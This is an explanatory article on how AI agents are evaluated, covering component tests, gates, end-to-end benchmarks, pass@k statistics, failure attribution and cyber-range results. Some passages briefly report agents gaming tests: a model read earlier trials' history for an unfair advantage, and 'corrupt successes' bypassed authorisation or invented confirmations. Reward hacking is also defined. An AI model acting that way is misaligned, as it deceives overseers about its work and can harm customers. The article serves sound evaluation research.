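# Structuring evaluations of AI agents: component tests, pass-or-fail gates and end-to-end benchmarks

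## What are the parts of an AI agent evaluation?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps. It can search a database, run code, move money or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. An evaluation of an agent, or "eval", is a test that gives the agent a job and scores its performance by a fixed rule. Companies use evaluations to choose a model, to find out what broke when they changed a product, and to decide whether to release it. Researchers use them to follow progress in the field.

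Evaluations differ in how much of the agent they cover and in what happens when the agent fails. A component test covers one part or one skill of an agent, while the rest stays fixed or simulated. An end-to-end benchmark is a set of complete tasks, and the agent gets credit for a task if it reaches the required result. A gate is a test whose failure blocks a pass or a release, whatever the other scores are.

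### The agent and the test around it

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the code around the model: prompts, tools, memory, control loop and retry rules. It sends the model its instructions and the user's message. If the model responds with a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit.

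Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines the thing under test as the harness and the model working together. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The agent resolved 63.5% of the issues with one harness and 34.9% with the other.

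Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the trial succeeded, and one task can have several graders.

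Anthropic illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end the conversation by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A language model can write this just as easily after a failed booking as after a successful one. A grader that reads only the message would pass both, so a careful grader checks the database.

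Anthropic also advises developers to grade what the agent produced instead of the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. But some requirements concern the steps themselves. If a support agent pays the right customer without first checking her identity, the database ends up the same as if it had checked, so a grader can find the difference only in the transcript.

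Grading with a program is fast, cheap and repeatable, but programs tend to reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. A language model can grade free text, although its verdicts vary from run to run and people have to calibrate them. Human experts set the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive.

The evaluation harness is a separate piece of software that sets up the environment, runs the trials, calls the graders and adds up the results. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in how results were added up in tau-bench, a widely used benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and the agent under test handles support for an airline, a shop or a phone company. The code treated empty replies as technical faults, retried them, and dropped the trial from the total if they persisted. One small model scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under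 that rule and 28.7% once Yano and colleagues counted such trials as failures.

### A refund agent

An online shop might use an AI support agent to handle refunds. A customer asks for a refund on a pair of headphones. The agent looks up the customer and her order, reads the shop's refund policy, decides whether the policy allows a refund and for how much, issues the refund through a payment tool, and writes a reply. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires human approval for refunds above $100. The headphones cost $60 and arrived 12 days ago, so the right result is a $60 refund.

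A component test might cover only the refund decision. The testers write an order record and the policy by hand, give both to the model, and ask whether to refund and how much. They prepare a hundred cases, including deliveries 29 and 31 days old and orders of $99 and $101, and a program checks each answer against the correct one. The test needs no simulated customer or payment tool, so it is easy to repeat after every change to the prompt.

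As a pass-or-fail gate, the shop could require that the agent never pay anyone who has not shown that the order is theirs. The testers run trials in which a stranger who knows an order number asks for the money to be sent to a different card. If the agent pays in any trial, the shop does not release the agent, even if it handles every honest customer perfectly.

An end-to-end task runs the whole conversation. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent works on a copy of the shop's database. A program then checks for exactly one refund of $60 against the right order, with no other record changed. Anthropic's guide outlines a similar refund task with more graders. A model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly, while programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and finished within ten turns.

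An evaluation with several graders needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Under compensatory scoring, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another, so a warm, well-written reply could offset a missing refund. Under conjunctive scoring, every required measure must reach its own minimum. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a high average.

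### What comes from software testing, and where it fits badly

The levels come from software engineering, where a unit test checks the smallest testable piece of a program in isolation, an integration test checks whether the pieces work together, and an acceptance test checks whether the finished system does what its users want. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) applied these levels to agents at BMW and Amazon Web Services. They kept the "test automation pyramid", with many cheap unit tests at the bottom and a few expensive acceptance tests at the top. An agent moves up a level only after it has passed every test below, and a failed check stops the release, so each level also works as a gate.

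For the refund agent, a unit test would call the payment tool directly and check that it records $60 when the input is 60. An integration test would check that the harness passes the order number from the lookup to the payment tool. To make such a test repeatable, Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns answers the testers wrote in advance. This exposes faults in the harness and the tools quickly and at almost no cost. The mock can't show whether the real model would have made the same call, so they also script the first part of a conversation and then switch to the real model. They report benefits such as faster diagnosis of failures, but these are their developers' impressions from a few case studies, and they say that measuring the effect would take a much larger study.

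The scheme assumes that the same input gives the same output, which agents do not guarantee. One developer quoted in *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) found unit tests ineffective: "Even for the same input there could be different outputs". Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a two-point gain from a single run may well be luck. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to zero. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

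Often there is also no single correct output to compare against. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, "failed" a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had in mind. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found many such gaps in the same airline's rules. One rule forbids changes to basic economy flights and another lets every passenger change cabin, but no rule covers whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents try this and others refuse. The rules can be read to support either choice, but the grader accepts only one.

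Agents are also hard to divide into components. In a conventional program, the payment module has a boundary, and an engineer can test its inputs and outputs. In the refund agent, one model reads the policy, makes the decision and writes the reply, and whatever it has read so far affects what it does next. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. They add that integration tests and end-to-end tests are hard to tell apart while an application is not fully deployed. Testers create the refund agent's "decision component" by writing its inputs themselves, and these may differ considerably from what the model receives in a real conversation, for example after ten messages from an angry customer.

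### Counting successes over several trials

Since trials vary, one attempt per task is a thin basis for a judgement, and two measures summarise several. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

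pass^k = p^k

Take a refund agent that handles a task correctly 75% of the time. Over three trials the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and the chance of three successes is 0.75³, about 42%. The two measures start from the same number and move apart:

| Trials (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23.7% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.6% |

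Pass@k suits work where somebody can keep the one good attempt, as when a programmer asks for several patches and runs them all. Pass^k is closer to what a shop needs from an agent that issues refunds, because the shop can't try several refunds and then choose the correct one, so the agent has to get each customer's case right the first time.

Testers don't know p exactly, so they estimate both measures from a batch of trials. With m trials and c successes, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes, or C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures, or 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k). If the refund agent succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, the estimates for k = 3 are 39.9% for pass^3 and 99.1% for pass@3, close to the figures above.

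The simple formulas hold for one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average score into them gives wrong answers. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. Putting that average into the formulas gives a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%. The values differ because some tasks are harder than others. For example, if an agent always solves one of a benchmark's two tasks and never solves the other, its average score is 50%, and its pass@k and pass^k are also 50% for any number of trials. The correct method is to compute pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average the results.

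Each trial should start from a clean environment so that earlier trials don't affect its result. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

### When a test measures what it should

Running more trials does not fix a faulty test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions that a sound benchmark must meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

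Tau-bench violated the first condition. Some of its airline tasks involve requests that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Task validity can also fail in the other direction, when a capable agent can succeed only by chance. Yano and colleagues found tasks in which the customer has several payment cards on file and never indicates which one to use. Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, has adopted many fixes from users, but in October 2026 Yano and colleagues still counted about 10% of the airline and retail tasks as invalid.

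SWE-bench Verified shows how outcome validity can fail. Its grader runs a set of unit tests on the agent's patch, and a wrong patch can pass if the tests miss an unusual case. A grader for the refund agent would have the same fault if it checked only that a refund exists, not its amount. A $600 refund for the $60 headphones would then count as a success.

Gaps like these encourage reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the task's designers intended. A score can also mislead because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or answers. The model may then be recalling answers from training.

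Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers tune agents to the tests they run, so a shop that grades only the agent's reply will tend to get pleasant replies. If it grades only the database, it will tend to get correct entries, along with any shortcut the test allows.

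## How is one part of an agent tested on its own?

To build a component test, testers choose the part, replace everything else with fixed or simulated versions, supply the part's inputs, and grade its output.

For example, the shop may want to know whether its refund agent finds the right rules in a long policy handbook. The testers run only the search step, without the customer, the payment tool or the reply. They write questions such as "Can I return opened headphones?" and note which passages a correct decision would need. A program then calculates precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, and recall, the share of needed passages that the search returned. If a decision needs three passages and the search returns two of them plus two irrelevant ones, precision is 50% and recall is 67%. The missing passage could be the one that requires human approval above $100, in which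 case the model couldn't apply that rule.

### Choosing the part and writing the cases

*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, advises developers to start with the parts that need no model, as Kohl and colleagues also advise. It then recommends bringing in the live model and testing each prompt, the search and the choice of tools separately, so that a failure points to one thing to fix.

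Badagi and colleagues grade a tool call separately on whether the model chose the right tool and whether it passed the right inputs. The refund agent might choose the payment tool correctly but enter $600 instead of $60, or enter the correct $60 into a tool that issues store credit. A single "tool use" score would not show which error occurred.

Search, tool choice, memory and the planner are components of the harness that a developer can replace or rewrite. Reading a policy, writing a database query and counting the days since delivery are skills of the model. Several components may rely on the same skill, and developers can't replace it separately from the model. If the refund decision is wrong for deliveries 29 and 31 days old, the model may have misread the policy or miscounted the days. To find out which, testers can state the number of days in the input. If the errors disappear, the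 model was miscounting.

A model can be strong in one skill and weak in a closely related one. *MobilePA-Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as phone assistants on 1,705 tasks in a simulated phone with 212 tools. On the tool-use tasks, the models averaged 87.3% at keeping track of what earlier messages referred to, but 72.1% at choosing a tool and filling in its inputs, and 70.1% at recognising limits and recovering from errors.

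The test cases should include some where the agent should act and some where it shouldn't. If every test customer deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everybody scores 100%. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in its chatbot. Testing only questions that call for a search encourages the model to search for almost everything, so the developers added questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

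### Perfect inputs or real ones

Most components receive their inputs from another component, so testers have to decide what inputs to use. They can write perfect inputs by hand, which shows how well the component works when every earlier step has succeeded. Or they can use the output of the real agent's earlier steps, which shows how well the component works within the agent. Perfect inputs stay the same, so results are comparable over time, but they are often cleaner and shorter than real ones. With real inputs, the component's score can change when somebody edits a different part of the agent.

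Running both versions helps to locate a fault. Suppose the refund agent decides 94 of 100 cases correctly when the testers supply the order record, and 80 when its own lookup supplies it. The decision step causes the six failures that remain with a correct record. The other 14 come from errors in the lookup or from the format of its results. To separate those two causes, the testers can supply correct records in the lookup's untidy format. This split is approximate because an error doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. For example, a wrong delivery date does no harm if it and the true date both fall within the 30-day refund period.

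Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ADRA-Bank*, built this comparison into a benchmark for research agents, which search the academic literature and write a report. They divide such an agent into a planner, a retriever and a reasoner, and define two modes:

| Part | Input in end-to-end mode | Input in isolated mode |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The question | The question |
| Retriever | The question and the agent's own plan | The question and an expert's plan |
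| Reasoner | The question, the agent's own plan and the sources it found | The question, an expert's plan and the correct sources |

The planner comes first, so its test is the same in both modes. If the retriever does badly with the agent's plan but well with the expert's plan, the problem is in the planner. If it does badly with both, the retriever itself has a problem. The same reasoning applies to the reasoner, which writes the report.

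The benchmark has 200 questions from ten disciplines, each based on a published paper. For each question, experts wrote a plan of five to ten sub-tasks, listed the correct sources, and wrote true and false statements about the paper. A language model checks the report against these statements. In end-to-end mode, the commercial agents found the paper behind a research question 62% to 76% of the time. When the question came from a review article, the sources they found overlapped with its bibliography by less than 4%.

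The table compares the accuracy of the reports in the two modes, for the two best agents and the corresponding models:

| | Research papers, end-to-end | Research papers, isolated | Reviews, end-to-end | Reviews, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 61.4% | 85.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 61.7% | 69.1% | 58.2% | 87.2% |

With perfect inputs, OpenAI's model gained 24 points on research papers but only 3 on reviews. This suggests that better searching would do little to improve its reports on reviews, even though its search results for them were very poor. Google's model, by contrast, gained 7 points on research papers and 29 on reviews.

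These differences are weaker evidence than the two-mode design was meant to provide, because more than the inputs changed. The end-to-end runs used finished research products, while the isolated runs used the models underneath them. For research papers, the "correct source" was also the paper from which the experts had written the statements, so the isolated test was close to reading comprehension. The isolated runs also skipped the retriever, so they couldn't separate bad plans from bad searching. Guo and colleagues nevertheless call planning the strongest limiting factor, because no model's plan scored above 28% for matching the expert's, on a measure that combines precision and recall. But a plan can differ from the expert's and still be good. A cleaner experiment would keep one agent and replace one input at a time.

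### What a perfect component would be worth

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill2Query*, changed a single input in this way. They studied agents that look up written procedures in a library. Developers call these documents "skills", which is a different sense of the word from the skills of a model. The library held 26,262 of them. Three models answered 747 questions about applying theorems, each of which had one right document. They answered with no document, with the document that the search ranked first, and with the right document, which the researchers supplied:

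| Model | No document | Retrieved document | Ideal document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.1% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.8% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.3% |

The last column is an upper bound on what better searching could achieve with this library. GPT-5.4 scores about half a point below it, or four questions out of 747, so better searching would barely improve its score. It fails 16% of the questions even when given the ideal document, so those failures must have a cause other than search. Better searching could help DeepSeek-V4-Flash more, by about 25 questions. With a weaker retriever, it scored 73.4%, no better than with no document at all.

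The bound applies to the current documents, and better-written ones might raise it. The models also answered in one step, so the result may not carry over to long tasks. The next section covers whether improving one component leads to more completed tasks in general.

### Finding a record, following the rules and finishing the job

An agent can retrieve the right information and still fail to use it. In MobilePA-Bench's 376 memory tasks, a program therefore checks separately whether the agent retrieved the records it needed, whether it met all the memory requirements (including limits on what it may do), and whether it completed the task. To pass, the agent must meet the requirements and complete the task.

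Across the 14 models, agents retrieved the needed records 83.8% of the time and met the full requirements 74.0% of the time. When they met the requirements, they completed the task 89.2% of the time. Multiplying the last two rates gives an overall success rate of about 66%. The retrieval rate covers only the tasks that call for retrieval, so it can't simply be multiplied with the other two.

Qwen-3.8-Max passed 275 of the 376 tasks, failed the memory requirements in 66, and met them but failed the task in the other 35. Its developers would therefore look first at how it retrieves records and keeps to the limits. In the tests of written procedures, Gemini-3.6-Flash had to load the right procedure before acting. It did so in 98.5% of tasks but both loaded the procedure and finished the job in only 68.5%, so most of its failures came after loading.

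These checks can show whether the agent retrieved a customer's preference for aisle seats, but not whether the preference influenced the booking. The benchmark gives the agent another perfect input, a short list of tools that includes the ones it needs. An agent that has to find its tools among hundreds may do worse.

### Checking the path

Testers can also grade the path an agent takes through a task by checking the transcript for the tools it called, the inputs it passed and the order of the calls. The strictest check compares the calls with a single reference sequence. Anthropic found such tests too rigid. The refund agent, for example, has to look up the purchase, read the policy and verify the customer's identity before it pays. It can take these steps in six sequences, all acceptable, but a test with one reference sequence rejects five of them. The test would also fail an agent that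 reads the policy twice.

MobilePA-Bench ran the same 200 tasks under two sets of rules. One required the agent to load a written procedure before using any other tool, while the other also allowed it to call tools directly. Under the freer rules, the share of runs that both followed the expected procedure and finished the task was lower for every model, with the largest drop, 55.5 points, for Qwen-3.7-Max. A grader that required the procedure would have failed every run that skipped it, including those in which the agent finished the task by a permitted shortcut. MobilePA-Bench therefore assigns each task a check in advance, based on one of three things: the tool calls where a particular operation matters, the final state where several paths are valid, or written criteria where the conversation matters.

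A looser check lists the required calls, as Anthropic's refund task does, and ignores their order. But an agent can pass this check even if it pays before verifying the customer's identity, and the money may go to a stranger. A better rule accepts all six valid orders by requiring identity verification to succeed before the payment call and allowing the other calls in any order.

Violations that leave the outcome unchanged may be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right result by breaking the rules, such as by bypassing authorisation, inventing a confirmation or giving the customer the wrong policy. The paper re-examined successful runs on tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and found such violations in 27% to 78% of them, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). These violations include false statements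 as well as steps in the wrong order, so checks on the order of tool calls would catch only some of them.

Checks on intermediate steps are also useful when an agent fails. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. However, developers may start to tune the agent to these checks.

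### Tracing a failed run to one step

Developers use component tests to look for faults under controlled conditions. They also have many transcripts of complete runs that failed, which take time to read. Automated failure attribution uses a program or a language model to find the step that caused the failure.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table, so the team answered five instead of six at step 19.

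*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive error from the origin of the failure, which can come earlier. The origin is the earliest point at which the state of the task went wrong in a way that led to the failure. If a faulty lookup returns another customer's order and the refund agent pays without noticing the wrong name, the origin is the lookup, but annotators could reasonably call the payment the decisive error.

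The usual measure is step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which the method names exactly the right step. When several agents work together, researchers also report agent accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is coarser, since a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

The newest results depend heavily on where the failures came from. Some benchmarks collect natural failures and have people mark the decisive step. Who&When Pro, the largest in the table below, contains artificial ones. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, its makers insert one error into a successful run and keep the run if it then fails, so they know which step caused the failure. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording and tested it on both kinds:

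| Method | Benchmark | Failures | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro | 6,257 artificial | 90.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro (sample) | 300 artificial | 80.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 184 natural | 52.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | CatchBench | 126 natural | 37.5% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | 218 natural | 27.1% |

The high scores on artificial failures are probably a poor measure of debugging ability. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the inserted errors leave traces. In one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, the written reasoning stops right after the inserted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is correct 99.7% of the time, whatever the reasoning says. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers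 added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. On a different benchmark, a simple program that looked only at the words of the current step found 65.7% of the artificial errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. Duan and colleagues' program also scores each step by its own wording. It still found 86.8% of the artificial errors after they masked the content words, which suggests that it too relies on such traces.

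For natural failures, then, the best methods name the right step at most about half the time, but they get close more often. Deng and colleagues found that a language model that read the whole transcript named the exact step in 14.7% of the Who&When failures and came within three steps in 72.8%. On CatchBench, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' program ranked highest included the right one 78% of the time. *CoLFA* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 1.84% to 3.26% over the best earlier methods while processing 66% to 90% less text.

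In customer-support runs, the decisive errors tend to come at the end. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always blaming the last step was correct for 88% of a small model's failed airline runs and 96% of its failed retail runs. Many of these runs consisted of a single action. A tool that traces the refund agent's failures would have to be more accurate than that rule to be worth using.

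Even imperfect diagnoses can be useful. When Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that writes new instructions for an agent, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than when the same system worked without them. But their method relies on a language model's judgement that correcting a step would have made the run succeed. A developer can test that judgement by correcting the step and rerunning the agent from there several times, since a single success could be luck.

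## Do good component scores mean that the whole agent will work?

An agent with very good parts can still fail most of its tasks if the tasks are long. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole task succeeds is then

p^n

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 32-step task about 19% of the time. If it can retry a failed step once, the step fails only when both tries fail. If the two tries are independent, success per step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and the agent completes about 92% of these tasks.

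| Success per step | 5 steps | 32 steps | 32 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% | 99.7% |

The refund task has about five steps: find the order, read the policy, decide, pay and reply. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, something would go wrong for roughly one customer in four.

Small differences between components matter on long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the success rate over 32 steps. Most component tests are too small to measure such differences. If an agent passes 97 of 100 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91.5% to 99.4%, which would mean a success rate of 6% to 82% over 32 steps.

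### Where the formula goes wrong

Steps are rarely independent or equally likely to succeed. Suppose that every step succeeds in half of all tasks, while each step in the other half has a 90% chance of success. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the agent now completes 52% of the 32-step tasks instead of 19%, because its failures are concentrated in the hard tasks. This clustering also makes retries less useful. One retry per step raises the completion rate to 86%, compared with 92% when failures are independent. If a step fails because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, a retry will probably fail too.

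Differences between steps have the opposite effect. An agent that always succeeds at 31 steps and never at the remaining one has an average success rate of 97%. The formula gives it a 36% chance of completing the task, but its real chance is zero.

Recovery depends on whether the agent notices the failure. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the agent notices half of its failed steps and retries those once, it has a 43% chance of completing all 32 steps. Retrying also can't fix some mistakes. Once the refund agent has sent money to the wrong card, calling the payment tool again won't get it back.

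A step can also pass its own test and still give the next step worse input than that step was tested on. The refund agent's decision step, for example, scored 94% with hand-written records but 80% with records from the agent's own lookup. Suppose the lookup finds the right order 98% of the time, the payment step succeeds 99% of the time, and the reply step succeeds 97% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the 94% gives an estimate of 88% for the whole agent. The 80% already includes the lookup's errors, so multiplying it by only the payment and reply rates gives a better estimate, 77%.

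Errors do not always spread, however. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with video and sound, includes multi-turn conversations. Its developers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones. This sometimes improved scores on later turns, but not always by much, because the models often failed to connect the correct answers with the video.

The formula also assumes that there is only one way to do the task. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with libraries of written procedures that always included the one matching the task. As the library grew from 5 procedures to 100, the matching procedure fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents opened, but their success rate on the tasks stayed stable. Agents sometimes succeeded with a related procedure, and sometimes failed with the matching one. A low component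 score is therefore also weak evidence that an agent can't do the whole task, which matters in tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Single skills and a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run component tests and end-to-end tests on the same models. In the component tests, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Each of these security challenges tests specific skills in a self-contained setting, at one of four levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert". The end-to-end tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM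 Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives both kinds of result for an Anthropic model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert challenges, and no model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

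Nobody could have calculated the range result from the 73%. If every step were as hard as an expert challenge and allowed only one try, the formula would give about a 1 in 24,000 chance of finishing. To finish 3 runs in 10, an agent needs an average success rate of about 96% per step. So most steps must be easier than an expert challenge, or the agent must recover from many of its failures. Recovery probably plays a large part. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview kept getting further as it used more of them. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had already found this pattern in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Multiplying the computing budget by the same factor added about the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off.

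The range separated the models more clearly than many of the single-skill challenges did. Mythos Preview completed over 85% of the "apprentice"-level challenges, which UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* called broadly comparable to GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On the range, Mythos Preview was six steps ahead of its nearest rival. The number of complete runs is weaker evidence of a difference, because with 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

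Compounding could explain the wider gap, since small differences per step grow over a long chain. Another explanation is that models scoring around 85% on the single-skill tests have little room left to differ. By May 2026 this ceiling seriously limited those tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest challenges, each of which AISI expected to take a human expert over eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of them, and also on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Yet a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in only 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Almost perfect scores on long single tasks therefore left end-to-end performance very uncertain.

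The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only 7 steps, but no model had completed it before. The version AISI tested in April got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty when the steps differ, because it depends on how a test's designers divide the work.

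### Models with equal skills and unequal results

A stricter check compares models that have similar component scores. If the component test measures what matters for complete tasks, these models should also do about equally well on those tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made such a comparison in July 2026. Anyone can download and run open-weight models.

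GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model that AISI had tested, matched Opus 4.6 on 70 single-skill tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single-skill tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. In both cases, the component test made the open-weight model look better than the range did.

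GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the record of progress can't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Testers could find out by starting the model just after the difficult step. If it then completed the range, the cause would be a missing skill, and a component test for that skill might have predicted the failure. AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence than the single-skill results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

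Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, compared two OpenAI models on several kinds of test. Its results appear in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Scenarios with many stages | 27% | 59% |
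| Challenges on real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

The models differed by at most 15 points on the single tasks and by 32 points on the long scenarios. Evasion scores hardly changed, so a lack of the skill that the evasion tasks measure probably didn't hold GPT-5.6 Sol back in the scenarios. The 226 challenges in the last row also separated the models well, although each set only one objective, on a real system with no planted weakness, so a difficult test of a narrower job can be as informative as a long test made of easier steps.

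AISI has since built harder ranges, though it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until about October 2026 after an incident that its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger defences and no planted route through the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's simpler network tasks and 32 points higher on its scenarios, and the gap was wider still on Zero Energy.

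Success rate on Zero Energy doesn't separate the two Astra models, but time and cost do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The simulated company had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI planted no attack route, so it had no list of steps to turn into component tests beforehand.

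### Correct histories and the agent's own

Comparisons between models don't show whether a particular improvement in a component score carries over to complete tasks. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) at Dialpad, a business communications company, tested this on customer support, the refund agent's field.

Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned four small open-weight models, training them further on 5,834 example decisions from artificial support conversations. They tested each model before and after this training on 84 new conversations, which contained 376 written replies and 166 tool calls.

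In the next-turn test, the model receives the correct history of the conversation up to some point and produces the next reply or tool call. A language model judges whether this action is acceptable, and a separate program checks whether each tool call exactly matches the reference. In the replay test, the model works through the whole conversation with its own earlier replies and calls as the history. A tool call has to match the reference, but the model gets up to two retries. It completes the workflow if it reaches the end without an unresolved tool error. Of the 84 conversations, 77 require tools.

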